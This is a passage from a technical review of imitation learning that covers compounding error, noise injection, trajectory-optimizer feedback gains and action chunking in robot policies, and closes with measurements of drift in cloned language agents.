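CCIL policies still did better than plain cloning. Ke and colleagues report that CCIL did best on 10 of 14 simulated tasks, including drone flying and car racing. The table gives average scores over ten training runs on the other eight tasks, with sensor and motor noise during testing. The middle column shows a simpler method that augments the data with random noise.

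| Task | Plain cloning | Random noise | CCIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,984 | 1,564 | 2,631 |
| Walker2D | 1,923 | 2,893 | 3,538 |
| Ant | 2,965 | 3,777 | 3,338 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,309 | 8,469 | 8,757 |
| CoffeePull | 3,553 | 3,073 | 4,168 |
| ButtonPress | 3,693 | 3,663 | 3,775 |
| CoffeePush | 1,288 | 2,551 | 2,484 |
| DrawerClose | 3,247 | 4,227 | 4,145 |

CCIL has a higher average than plain cloning on every task, but a simpler method beats CCIL on three of them. Results also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 1,410 for plain cloning on Walker2D.

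CCIL derives every label from the original recordings, so it can't add information that they lack. When two systems produce identical recordings, as in the earlier example, fitting a model to those recordings can't show which system produced them either. Ke and colleagues also warn that the labels only steer a policy back toward states the expert visited. A policy could in principle stay among a few of those states and never finish the task.

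### Recording how the expert would respond

Some expert programs calculate their response to small disturbances as a by-product. A *trajectory optimizer* uses a model of the dynamics to repeatedly improve a planned path until it finds no better one nearby. Some of these optimizers also output *feedback gains*, numbers that specify how each action should change if the state is slightly off the plan.

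Gains show how the expert would correct an offset, which the toy car's recordings did not. A gain of −0.5 means the expert would steer back half of any offset, even though it never had one to correct. If an unsteered car keeps its offset, a policy with the same slope has a = 0.5, and its deviations die out.

Le Hellard, Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating trajectory optimization with Sobolev-trained diffusion policies*, train diffusion policies to match both the actions and the gains. TaSIL had matched an expert's derivatives before, but with policies that compute an action in one pass. The loss is

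squared error in the actions + w × squared error in the slopes,

where w sets the weight of the second term. Their policies predict 32 steps at a time, so the team multiplies the gains through the known dynamics to work out how a disturbance now should alter each later step. Comparing full tables of slopes would be expensive, so training checks one random direction at a time, which still roughly doubles the training time.

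Trajectories generated by an optimizer contain especially few recoveries, because a locally optimal path has no missteps to correct. An earlier project needed about 200,000 of them to train a diffusion policy for a quadrotor. Le Hellard and colleagues found that training on feedback gains as well usually cut the number needed by a factor of five to ten. With torque control, their policy learned to swing up a pendulum from three trajectories, while the same network trained without gains kept failing.

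The team mainly uses the policy to give the optimizer a good starting point. On a double pendulum, the optimizer alone failed to converge 80 percent of the time. Once the policy had gone through several rounds of trajectory collection and retraining, the optimizer needed only about 35 iterations when it started from the policy's path. The gains made less difference on a quadrotor course with nine obstacles, where the optimizer took 16.3 seconds alone, 9.0 seconds with a diffusion policy without gains, and 7.8 seconds with one with gains.

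Like TaSIL, the method can't work from recordings of human demonstrators alone.

### Noise of a fixed size

If a system is unstable without control, no way of learning from undisturbed recordings can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang and colleagues prove that simple noise during recording removes this obstacle when the dynamics and policies are smooth. Their procedure is:

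1. Record half of the episodes as usual.
2. In the other half, let the expert choose an action u at each step, execute u + σz, and record the state together with u. Here z is a random vector of length at most 1 and σ sets the size of the noise.
3. Train one policy on all the recordings by ordinary cloning.

Unlike DART, this procedure uses the same noise in every direction and collects all the data at once, so it doesn't require training or running a policy during collection.

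In the two systems with identical recordings, the hidden coordinate h never moves without noise. If noise pushes h to 0.1, the expert's next correction for h is −0.125 in the first system and about +0.094 in the second, so a single disturbed step is enough to show which response is right.

The labels have to be the expert's intended actions. Suppose the driver is in the centre of the lane and the noise turns the wheel to the right. Recording the executed action would teach the network to steer right from the centre, and only a large amount of data would average this out. Some reinforcement learning theory favours such noisy labels, because they give every action a chance of appearing in the data. Zhang and colleagues compared noisy and clean labels on HalfCheetah, a running two-legged body in MuJoCo, with noise of about 0.4 on each control in a range from −1 to 1. Training on noisy labels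 was catastrophic, while training on clean labels, with the same noise in the executed actions, improved on plain cloning.

### Why some recordings must stay undisturbed

Injecting noise during every recording keeps the expert away from the states it normally visits. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can leave an error that cannot be detected from the noisy recordings, however many are collected.

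In one example, the dynamics are x_next = x + u and the expert always plays u = −x. Without noise, the expert goes straight to zero and stays there, but with noise it lands at σz, a new random point each time. That point is often close to zero with one control but almost never with many, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. If z is uniform over the unit ball, the chance of landing within σ/2 of zero is 1 in 2 for one control, 1 in 64 for six and 1 in 131,072 for 17.

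A policy can copy the expert everywhere except within σ/2 of zero, where it has a small smooth bump, and still fit nearly any set of disturbed recordings perfectly. A single undisturbed recording would reveal the bump. When the policy runs without noise, it reaches zero at the second step and the bump then pushes it away. If C limits the policy's curvature, the bump can be as high as a constant times Cσ², so the squared trajectory error can be of order C²σ⁴.

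If all the recordings were noisy, engineers would have to keep the noise small to limit this hidden error, but small noise makes the expert's response hard to measure. With noise of size σ, a policy whose actions are off by δ can have a slope that is off by roughly δ/σ. Adding undisturbed recordings allows larger noise, because they determine the policy on the expert's path and the noisy recordings are needed only to determine its slope around that path.

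### Why equal noise reaches the right directions

Adding equal noise to every control spreads the states more in some directions than in others. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is an advantage, because a policy's mistakes affect the state through the same controls.

For small deviations, the difference δx between a disturbed run and the expert's run follows

δx_next ≈ (A + BK)·δx + B·δu.

A describes how a deviation evolves without a response, B how the actions move the state, and K how the expert responds. The disturbance δu can be injected noise or a learner's mistake. After t steps, the spread from the noise is about σ²W, where the matrix W, called the *controllability Gramian*, adds up the effects of all earlier disturbances.

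In an invented example, steering noise moves a car's sideways position at full strength and its speed at a tenth of that strength, and 90 percent of either deviation survives each step while the expert drives. If the steering noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation settles at about 0.23 for position and 0.023 for speed. The recordings therefore contain little information about speed deviations, but the learner's steering mistakes would also affect speed only a tenth as much as position. Zhang and colleagues prove that the learner can ignore directions in which deviations stay small enough.

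Their proof, like the one for TaSIL, uses a tube around the expert's path, but this tube is much thinner in directions the actions can't reach directly. If its radius is ε in the directly reachable directions, a radius of order ε² is enough in the others, because deviations arise there only through the curvature of the dynamics and policies. The noise only has to cover the directions in which errors can grow, whereas the earlier theorem for spread-out expert data required spread across a full-dimensional region.

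### The theorem

Trajectory error, in this result, adds up the squared distance between rollout and expert, in states and actions, over all H steps, counting at most 1 per step. Imitation error adds up the squared errors in the predicted actions on the mixed recordings. Zhang and colleagues prove that

trajectory error ≤ constant × (H/σ²) × imitation error.

The constant depends on how stable the system is under the expert and on how smooth the policies and dynamics are, but not on H. The bound therefore grows linearly with the length of the task instead of exponentially. Halving σ quadruples the bound, so larger noise gives a tighter bound, up to a limit set by the smoothness of the problem.

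A finer version of the result shows that the trajectory error is at most the sum of two terms. The first is a constant times the imitation error on undisturbed recordings, at any horizon. The second is proportional to H times the chance of a large error on the mixed recordings, meaning one whose square exceeds a threshold of order σ². If large errors are not unusually common compared with the average, the dependence on H vanishes once imitation error falls below about σ⁴/H. For 300 steps and σ = 0.5, that is about 0.0002, ignoring constants. Noise therefore helps most while the policy is still inaccurate, and beyond some number of noisy recordings, adding more should help little.

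### Cheetah and humanoid

Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure on HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid, using trained networks as experts and episodes of 300 steps. They gave DAgger and DART the same number of recordings, split into five rounds of collection and retraining.

On HalfCheetah, cloning with large enough noise clearly beat plain cloning and roughly matched both methods that collect data in rounds. Performance improved with more noise, within the range the expert could tolerate. At σ = 0.5, mixing undisturbed and noisy recordings helped, but the exact proportions made little difference once there were enough noisy recordings, as the finer theorem predicts.

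On the humanoid, DAgger and DART could do worse than simple noise. The team blames the poor policies that DAgger ran in early rounds and the noise that DART shaped too aggressively. Laskey and colleagues had found that the two methods performed similarly on a humanoid, with up to 200 recordings and a different retraining schedule, so the ranking may depend on these differences in setup. The team also left error bars off the humanoid plot.

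Equal noise succeeded in the later study but failed for Laskey and colleagues. The size of the noise probably explains much of the difference. Laskey and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1 on each control, while the strongest humanoid noise in the later study was about 0.06 on each of 17 controls. The two simulators may scale actions differently, but a sixteenfold gap is large. The size of the noise may matter more than its shape.

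### Costs and limits

Injected noise makes a robot take actions the expert did not choose. Zhang and colleagues had to cap the humanoid's noise at the level where the expert's recordings still reached 80 percent of their full length, because a disturbed humanoid sometimes falls over. A fall in a simulator wastes a few seconds, but on a real robot it can break a joint. Noise injection is still safer than letting an early DAgger policy act, because a competent expert remains in control. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that equal noise may not suit highly dexterous work, where a small jolt can make the robot drop the part it is holding.

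Practitioners also have to choose the noise level. The theorem's limit on σ depends on constants that are unknown for a real robot, and DART's scaling factor is a guess about a policy that hasn't been trained yet. Both teams tried several levels and compared the resulting policies in rollouts, which is fast in a simulator but slow on hardware.

Contact is harder for all of these methods. A gripper that is a millimetre out of place may miss an object altogether, so a small disturbance can have a large effect. Zhang and colleagues' theorem assumes smooth dynamics, which rules out contact, and a smooth expert, which rules out some planning programs. Noise also helped their simulated bodies, which make and break contact with the ground, so it can help in cases the theorem doesn't cover. CCIL's advantage over cloning shrank when Ke and colleagues made their pendulum bounce off invisible walls,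 and Le Hellard and colleagues leave contact-heavy tasks to future work.

Finally, the expert has to be able to recover from the noise, since the theorem assumes that disturbances die out while the expert is in control. On a road with a cliff edge, noise injected near the edge would mostly produce recordings of cars going over. A person may also respond differently under noise, whereas the analysis of DART assumes that the supervisor's policy stays the same. If they react half a second late, or overcorrect because the controls feel unreliable, the learner will copy those late or excessive corrections.

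## Tests of why executing several actions at once helps

Robot engineers more often fight drift with *action chunking*, which needs no change to the recordings. The policy observes once, predicts a sequence of actions, called a *chunk*, and executes several of them before observing again. Many researchers think action chunking works by curing compounding error. If they are right, the size of its benefit shows how much compounding error harms ordinary cloned policies. Since 2025, three teams have tested that explanation, and two found that much of the benefit has other causes.

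### Acting without looking

The *prediction horizon* is the number of actions the policy outputs from one observation, and the *execution horizon* is the number it executes before the next observation. A robot that takes 20 actions a second and executes 8 of the 16 it predicts gets a new observation every 0.4 seconds. Between observations it acts in open loop, so if an object slips in its grip, it doesn't respond until the next one.

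Two projects made executing several actions at once standard in 2023. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), Zhao, Kumar and colleagues trained a cheap two-armed robot with a method they called Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT). They wanted to limit compounding errors in precise work and to cope with human demonstrators whose behavior changes over time. From ten minutes of demonstrations, the robot learned tasks such as opening a condiment cup and slotting in a battery, with success rates of 80 to 90 percent. Experiments on 15 simulated and real tasks in *Diffusion Policy* (2023) pointed to two critical design choices, repeatedly predicting action sequences and commanding the gripper's position.

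Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) write in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that, to their knowledge, nearly every large robot policy since ACT has executed chunks. Success typically rises with the execution horizon, peaks at an intermediate value and then falls. According to *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026), which concerns policies that take camera images and written instructions as input, a short execution horizon lets the robot respond sooner but requires more computation and more switches between separately predicted chunks.

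### Fewer decisions, fewer mistakes

The usual explanation is *horizon reduction*. A policy with an execution horizon of k makes H/k decisions in an episode of H steps. Suppose each chunk is wrong with probability ε, and a wrong chunk can ruin the rest of the episode. By the reasoning behind the H²ε theorem, the chance of any mistake is at most Hε/k, so the expected loss is at most H²ε/k. With H = 400 and ε = 0.0001, executing ten actions at a time cuts the bound from 16 to 1.6.

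The argument requires ε to stay the same when the policy predicts ten actions instead of one. If each of the ten actions had its own error rate of ε, a chunk would contain a mistake with probability close to 10ε, and the bound would be back near 16.

Executing several actions at once might also help because a chunk of actions reproduces the smooth, connected movements of a human better than separate decisions do, or because predicting many actions teaches the network more useful features. Executing long chunks hides the time a robot needs to compute its next action, but this can't explain the benefit in simulators, which pause while the policy computes.

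### Why chunks can stabilize a policy

Zhang and colleagues, who proved the noise-injection theorem, give a reason from control theory why executing several actions at once helps. Their result applies to systems that are incrementally stable in open loop, where a learned policy can still make errors grow by reacting wrongly.

In the earlier example, x_next = 0.5x + u, the learned policy responds to a deviation x with u = 0.7x, and the deviation grows by 20 percent per step. Now suppose the network predicts a chunk instead, and its actions are 0.7x, 0.35x, 0.175x and so on, halving each time. The size of the deviation at the next look depends on how many of these actions the robot carries out:

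| Actions executed before looking again | Deviation at the next look, as a multiple of x |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.05 |

The network's first reaction is equally wrong in every row. Looking less often gives the system time to settle before the next wrong reaction.

The theorem generalizes this. Let C and ρ be the constants of incremental stability, and let L limit how steeply the policy responds to the state. Zhang and colleagues assume that each chunk lists the actions some policy would take in some imagined system that it keeps stable. The imagined system need not resemble the real one. The chunked policy is then stable in the real system if the execution horizon is longer than

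log(a polynomial in L and C) / log(1/ρ).

A deviation shrinks by a factor of about ρ at every step of a chunk, while a wrong reaction enlarges it by some fixed factor, so the number of steps needed to cancel the enlargement grows with the logarithm of that factor. With ρ = 0.9, cancelling a tenfold enlargement takes 22 steps, and a hundredfold enlargement takes 44. Once the execution horizon is long enough, rollout error is at most a constant times on-expert error, however long the task is.

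The condition applies to the actions the robot executes. A policy that predicts 16 actions but executes one reacts at every step, so Simchowitz and colleagues' lower bound for simple policies applies to it. Zhang and colleagues tested a six-dimensional version of the hard system behind that bound, using 100 recordings of 64 steps. Policies with chunks of 1 to 16 actions all reached a training error of at most one in a million. In rollouts, frequent feedback made errors grow exponentially, and longer chunks reduced the growth. This benefit appeared even though the team did nothing to make the networks satisfy the theorem's condition about an imagined system.

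Chunking hurts performance when the system needs constant correction. If x_next = 1.5x + u and u is not adjusted in response, a deviation of 0.01 grows to 0.26 after eight steps. On the simulated HalfCheetah, which has no built-in stabilizing controller, executing whole chunks led to very poor performance. Robot arms that receive position commands usually have such controllers, but Goyal found that neither the passive dynamics nor replanning consistently shrank a small error added to an action.

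### Tool-Hang with an expert that has no memory

An expert is *Markovian* if its action depends only on the current state. People are not Markovian, because they remember what they have just done, so chunking could help for reasons unrelated to compounding error. Zhang and colleagues removed this possibility in a test on Tool-Hang, the precise insertion task from Robomimic. They trained a network on the benchmark's recordings, switched off its randomness and used it as the expert. The expert and the learners all saw the full state.

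The team trained learners with several prediction horizons on 100 successful episodes, then varied how many predicted actions each one executed. Executing slightly longer chunks drastically raised success, while the prediction horizon had little effect. Success fell again for very long chunks. Executing 32 actions at 20 per second leaves the robot without feedback for 1.6 seconds.

In a version with only 50 episodes, adding noise to half of the expert's recordings also helped. This works less well with long chunks, because the later actions in a recorded chunk respond to noise that occurred after the observation. The network can't predict that noise, so it can't distinguish useful corrections from random variation.

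Zhang and colleagues conclude that chunking helps even when the expert has no memory and the learner observes the full state. They think memory and better features probably also contribute when the demonstrators are human.

### Acting on an old observation

Lazzati and colleagues used a *delayed* policy, which resembles a chunked policy but decides at every step, so it can't benefit from horizon reduction. It has the same network as the chunked policy but chooses each action from an observation several steps old. With a delay of five, its action at step 100 is the sixth action of the chunk predicted from the observation at step 95, and its action at step 101 is the sixth action of the chunk predicted from step 96.

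On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, a policy that executed only the first action of each chunk succeeded 68.9 percent of the time. Executing ten actions per chunk raised this to 89.2 percent, and acting with a delay of five steps raised it to 94.0 percent.

A proof helps explain the result. Assume that a change in the state or the action moves the next state by no more than the size of the change, and that the policy's action changes by no more than the state does. If the robot is a distance d off the expert's path, a single-step policy's action can be wrong by d + ε, so the robot's distance at the next step can be 2d + ε. In the worst case, the distance doubles at every step, and the loss is of order 2^H·ε.

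With a chunk of k actions, every action depends on the observation at the start, when the distance was still d. Each action then adds at most d + ε, and after k steps the distance is at most (k + 1)d + kε. It grows by a factor of k + 1 over those steps instead of 2^k, so the loss is at most of order

(k + 1)^(H/k)·ε.

The delayed policy has the same bound, because it also responds to an older and usually smaller deviation. Over 100 steps, the factor multiplying ε is about 10^30 for single-step execution, 26 billion for k = 10 and 2,601 for k = 50. Despite this reduction, the bound is not very informative about a real task unless k is a large part of the horizon. Lazzati and colleagues also consider robots that move almost exactly to each commanded position. For these robots, the worst-case loss is of order H²ε for a single-step policy and at most of order H²ε/k for the chunked and delayed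 policies, the same reduction that the horizon-reduction argument predicts.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem assumes that deviations die out on their own, so long enough chunks stop the growth. Lazzati and colleagues' theorem allows deviations to persist, so chunks only slow the growth. Delay can also stop the growth in a stable system. In the example with x_next = 0.5x + u, always using the second action of the previous chunk shrinks the deviation by about 11 percent per step.

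### Pauses

The theorem for delayed policies requires later actions in a chunk to be as predictable as the first. On Libero-90, the later actions were easier to predict. Error on held-out recordings was lowest when the network predicted an action from the observation ten steps (half a second) earlier. If the demonstrators had been Markovian, the current observation would have predicted the action at least as well as an older one.

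In one Libero-90 task, opening the bottom drawer of a cabinet, the demonstrators reach the handle, stop for several steps and then pull. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so a single-step policy can't infer how long it has been waiting. If the pause lasts ten steps, the policy learns to move with a probability of about one in ten at each step. It then waits ten steps on average, but 4 percent of its waits last more than 30. A policy that acts on an observation from before the pause can learn when to pull.

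Memory does not explain all of the benefit of chunking. To gauge how much the demonstrators relied on memory in each task, Lazzati and colleagues measured how much better a delayed policy predicted the recorded actions than a single-step policy did. This measure correlated only weakly with the gain from chunking. In several tasks, chunked and single-step policies fitted the demonstrations about equally well, but the chunked policies succeeded far more often. The team attributes the rest of the benefit to compounding error.

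However, the measure may miss some effects of memory. In the drawer task, the prediction errors differ only around step 80, when the pause occurs, so a short pause can make a rollout fail while barely changing the average error.

### Many predictions of the same action

Delay was not enough on Robomimic. Lazzati and colleagues trained policies on 200 demonstrations per task from one experienced operator and measured these success rates, in percent:

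| Task | Single step | Chunk | Fixed delay | Random delay | Five networks, chunked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 98.5 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 88.3 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 41.5 |
| Tool-Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 87.6 |

On Tool-Hang, delay recovered only half of the gain from chunking. The team attributes the rest to *implicit ensembling*. An ensemble combines the outputs of several predictors and often makes smaller errors than its members do on average. A network that predicts chunks of 20 actions learns 20 predictors for each action, one from the current observation and one from each of the 19 before it. Chunked execution uses many of these predictors in turn, while a policy with a fixed delay uses only one.

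To test the idea, the team randomly chose a new delay of zero to nine steps before every action. This policy never commits to a sequence, but on every task in the table it either beat chunking or came within about three points of it. A real ensemble of five separately trained networks did even better, especially on Transport.

The account is incomplete because more accurate predictions alone do not explain why ensembling helps. Averaging the predictions from different delays lowered the error on held-out recordings below that of chunked execution, but it succeeded only 42.2 percent of the time on Tool-Hang. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that the random choice is critical, but they do not show why.

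Another experiment kept the old observation but drew each of ten actions separately, so that they no longer formed one joint plan. Success on Tool-Hang stayed at 75.2 percent, so smooth, connected sequences are unnecessary at 20 actions a second. At 50 to 60 actions a second, delayed policies fell short, and treating five actions as one unit improved them. The team suggests that people update their movements only 2 to 10 times a second, so neighboring actions belong together at a high recording rate.

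The main results held on a real robot arm that put a carrot in a bowl, took bread out of a toaster and put sushi in a cup. With 50 demonstrations per task and 50 trials per method, single-step policies did poorly, fixed delays did better, and random delays matched or beat chunking.

### Experts with and without memory

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, changed the expert instead of the learner. Their policies took the last two camera frames as input, predicted 15 actions and executed between 1 and 15 of them. The four simulated tasks were screwing a leg onto a table, pushing a T-shaped block, inserting a gear and doing a series of kitchen chores. Most of the experiments used at least 200 demonstrations.

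With human demonstrators, success peaked at an intermediate execution horizon on every task. The team replaced the people with Markovian experts, using hand-written programs for three tasks and a network trained by reinforcement learning for the T-shaped block task. With these experts, success was highest at or near an execution horizon of one and fell almost steadily as the horizon grew.

A program also moves more regularly than a person, so this comparison alone can't isolate the effect of memory. For the table leg, the team therefore added hidden behavior to the same program. The program waited for up to 16 steps before moving on, repeated its alignment movements a random number of times and followed small offsets chosen at the start of each episode. With these changes, the peak at an intermediate horizon returned.

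Videos of the failures suggest how chunks help. With short execution horizons, the robot often lined up the leg with its socket repeatedly without inserting it. Such loops can arise even if no single demonstration contains one. One person may move from position A to B and another from B to A, and a policy that sees only the last two frames can learn both moves and alternate between them. If the policy executes k actions at a time, it gets through any loop shorter than k actions before it chooses again.

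When the expert was Markovian, more frequent observation helped even though nothing in these tasks moves unexpectedly on its own. With long execution horizons, the table leg missed its socket or the table top slid away as the robot screwed in the leg. Policies that used a new observation at every step could correct their aim.

### How much compounding error adds

Zeng and colleagues then reduced compounding error directly on the table-leg task. If compounding error were the main reason long execution horizons help, the best-performing horizon should have moved closer to one action.

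They first varied the amount of data. With 100 demonstrations from the Markovian program, the best execution horizon was four, so some open-loop execution helped even though the expert had no memory. Increasing the data from 200 to 1,000 demonstrations favored shorter horizons only slightly.

The team also gave the policies expert corrections, using a form of DAgger in which a person decides when the expert should take over. Starting from 200 demonstrations, they ran three rounds of 40 corrections for each of five execution horizons and both kinds of expert. One person marked the moment of failure in 1,500 episodes. With the Markovian expert, corrections shifted the peak slightly toward short horizons. With the other expert, they did not noticeably change the peak. The corrections fixed missed insertions but not the endless alignment, perhaps because the expert giving them had the same hidden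 habits.

Noise injection with clean action labels, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, raised success at some settings but did not clearly move the peak. This evidence is weaker, and the team does not treat it as a clean test. They used the expert with hidden behavior, for which the noise theorem gives no guarantee, and had to remove velocities and earlier frames from the policy's input because these would have revealed the noise.

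These experiments measure which execution horizon gives the highest success, a narrower question than how much compounding error reduces success. Corrections can raise success at every horizon without changing which one is best.

### Letting the policy remember

If executing actions in chunks makes up for missing memory, a policy given more past frames should benefit less from it. With 200 human demonstrations of the table-leg task, the best execution horizon was six actions for a policy given 2 frames, and one or two for policies given 16 or 20. Similar shifts occurred on the other simulated tasks.

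Longer memory improved the best success rate less clearly. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with hidden behavior, the best long-memory policy succeeded 93.2 percent of the time and the best two-frame policy 90.6 percent. With 500 test episodes each, a gap of that size could be due to chance. On one of the two simulated versions of the block-pushing task, success fell substantially as memory grew. With a longer history, the network has to learn to handle more kinds of input from the same recordings.

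The team also tested two delicate tasks on a real two-armed robot, each with more than 500 demonstrations. It had to shake exactly one pill out of a bottle, or slide a paper slip into a bag barely larger than the slip. The table gives the number of successes in 20 trials when the robot executed 2, 4 or 8 actions, at ten actions a second:

| Frames seen | Pill, 2 | Pill, 4 | Pill, 8 | Slip, 2 | Slip, 4 | Slip, 8 |
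|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 8 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 14 | 11 |
| 12 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 15 | 13 | 13 |

With two frames, the robot did best when it executed eight actions at once, and with eight frames it did best when it executed two. This reversal appeared on both tasks, so it is more credible than any single result. The best long-memory policy beat the best short-memory one by three pills and one slip, but 20 trials are too few to establish differences that small.

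### Where the three teams disagree

Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of chunking to executing actions in open loop. Lazzati and colleagues matched the performance of chunking with policies that choose a new action at every step but base it on old observations. This result is compatible with the idea behind Zhang and colleagues' proof, because both methods keep the policy from reacting immediately to its latest error. But it also shows that a policy can get the benefit without committing to a sequence of actions.

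The other two teams differ on policies with a long history. Lazzati and colleagues write that these usually perform very poorly, probably because they need more data, whereas Zeng and colleagues made them work. Libero supplies 50 demonstrations per task, while most of Zeng and colleagues' experiments had 200 or more. Zeng and colleagues also gave some policies a separate image encoder for recent frames, but a version without it showed the same trend.

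The results conflict most on Tool-Hang, where Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit from chunks with a Markovian expert. Zeng and colleagues offer two possible explanations, one being that 50 to 100 episodes are so few that compounding error becomes unusually important. Their own result with 100 demonstrations supports this, as does the Libero-90 experiment in which Lazzati and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations per task. There, the lead of chunked over single-step execution shrank from 39 points with 10 demonstrations to 31 with 25 and 20 with 50.

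The other explanation is that the Tool-Hang expert succeeded only about 70 percent of the time, and Zhang and colleagues kept only its successful episodes. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this selection made the recorded behavior non-Markovian. That seems unlikely for a deterministic expert, because it takes the same action in a given state whether or not the episode later succeeds. Discarding failures changes which states the recordings contain but not the action recorded in each.

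The small amount of data is therefore the better explanation, but none of the three teams reports testing it on Tool-Hang with a Markovian expert and several hundred demonstrations.

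## Measurements of how far trajectories drift

The chunking theorem of Zhang and colleagues assumes that a small error in one action dies out while the robot carries out the rest of the chunk. Goyal checked how often this holds in twelve simulated manipulation tasks.

### Fitting a growth rate

Each test starts from a state in a recording or in a policy's own rollout. Goyal replays the next actions from that state twice. The second replay adds a random error to the movement in the first action, about as large as the trained policy's typical error on held-out recordings. If d_j is the distance between the two runs after j steps, the fit is

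log d_j ≈ α + λ·j.

The slope λ is the growth rate per step, and e^λ corresponds to ρ in the incremental stability formula. Goyal averages λ over eight random errors per state.

A state counts as *unstable* if the error grows and *stable* if it shrinks, provided the slope passes two tests. It must amount to at least a doubling or a halving over the fitted window, which for 24 steps means a λ of at least 0.029 in size. It must also be at least 2.365 times its standard error, so that its sign is unlikely to be due to chance. All other states are *unresolved*. The table gives the percentage of recorded states with each label in four of the tasks:

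| Task | Stable, 24 steps | Unstable, 24 steps | Stable, 8 steps | Unstable, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.0 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 69.7 |
| Tool-Hang | 1.4 | 31.3 | 1.2 | 65.6 |
| Coffee | 5.5 | 18.4 | 5.2 | 42.0 |
| Open cabinet | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 74.4 |

Across all twelve tasks, the stable share never exceeded 5.5 percent over 24 steps or 6.8 percent over eight. The share depends somewhat on the first test, and its highest value rises to 12.5 percent if that test requires only a 1.5-fold change.

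Most states are unresolved over 24 steps, usually because the slope is small rather than noisy. On Lift, 78 percent of recorded states failed the first test, and nearly all the states that passed it also passed the second. In terms of the toy car, *a* is within about 3 percent of 1 at the unresolved states, so an error mostly persists. This would be expected if the commands are relative movements, such as "one centimetre to the left", because a replay would not undo a wrong one.

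The share of states classed as unstable depends heavily on the length of the fitting window, because the gap between the two runs grows quickly at first and then levels off. Suppose a deviation grows 2.2-fold in eight steps and then stays constant. An eight-step fit gives a slope of 0.099, above the threshold of 0.087, so the state is classed as unstable. Over 24 steps the slope falls to about 0.025, below the threshold of 0.029, and the state is classed as unresolved, although the deviation is still 2.2 times its initial size. Goyal attributes the levelling off to limits set by the task's geometry. Some of the early growth may also come from the arm needing several steps to carry out the wrong command.

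### What replanning does to the error

Goyal then let the trained policy choose every action after the injected error. The two runs used the same random numbers, so differences in the policy's sampling could not make them diverge. Ten tasks had a policy that could be tested this way. Most states were again unresolved or unstable, and only 3 to 88 per task were stable.

Almost no states went from unstable in a replay, where the error grew, to stable under replanning, where it shrank. Many went from unstable to unresolved, which could mean that replanning stops the growth. Part of this change may come from the longer window used for the replanning fits. On tasks from two of the three benchmark families, those fits covered 24 steps, while the replays lasted only eight, the length of the policy's chunk. Lengthening the window is enough to move many states from unstable to unresolved. It is less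 likely to explain the shortage of stable states, because their share hardly changed with the window.

The diffusion policies in these tests were trained on ordinary demonstrations without disturbances. Goyal recommends training on disturbed states and recoveries but did not test whether this makes more states stable.

### One contraction rate for a whole task

The theorem by Zhang and colleagues applies to a system with a single ρ below 1. Goyal found a positive median λ in every set of replays, so e^λ was above 1 at the typical state. The rates varied widely within a task. On Tool-Hang, the 5 percent of recorded states with the lowest λ had values of −0.025 or less, which shrink an error to 55 percent of its original size or less over 24 steps. The 5 percent with the highest λ had values of at least 0.114, which enlarge an error at least 15-fold over the same number of steps.

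These measurements do not strictly contradict the theorem, because the stability formula has a constant C that allows some early growth. With C = 10 and ρ = 0.95, for example, a deviation may still be 2.9 times its initial size after 24 steps. But the bound then takes about 45 steps to fall back to the initial size, and the diffusion policies here predict only eight. Executing chunks raises success on some of these tasks, so the theorem probably does not explain most of that benefit. Goyal also concludes that arguments about compounding error do not fully explain it.

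Whether an error will grow is partly predictable. A network given camera images and joint readings could usually tell stable states from unstable ones in replays, but it estimated the growth rate poorly. Its predictions were less reliable under replanning.

This study has one author, and all twelve tasks run in the same physics engine. It adds only one error at a time, whereas a real policy makes a new error at every step, and it measures distance instead of task success. The growth rate also depends partly on the low-level controller that turns commands into motor forces. *Tune to Learn* (2026) proves that soft, heavily damped controller settings reduce the effect of independent action errors on the arm's position, so the same policy could drift less on a robot with different settings.

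*Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) compares an expert with cloned policies on a task that involves passing a parcel from one hand to the other and inserting it. One clone matched the expert while picking up and lifting the parcel, fell behind while turning it, and was furthest behind after insertion. Of its 47 failures, 45 were misaligned or jammed insertions. The median offset at the handoff was 5.5 millimetres and 3.1 degrees in failed attempts, and 3.9 millimetres and 2.2 degrees in successful ones. A difference of under two millimetres may therefore affect whether a tight insertion succeeds.

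### Language agents that leave the expert's path

Language agents have no physical position, so researchers measure their drift by comparing text. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* trained student models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to fix bugs by imitating an expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers collected 50 attempts per model on ten bugs, represented the history at each turn as 4,096 numbers, and fitted normal distributions to groups of ten attempts. They measured drift as the Fréchet distance between the student and expert distributions, which increases as their averages or spreads move apart.

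*Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer et al.) reports that the distance between the students' and the expert's trajectories dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising steadily. The two students drifted by very similar amounts, so the larger model did not stay closer to the expert. Groups of the expert's own attempts stayed close to each other throughout, so the drift was not just attempts spreading out over time.

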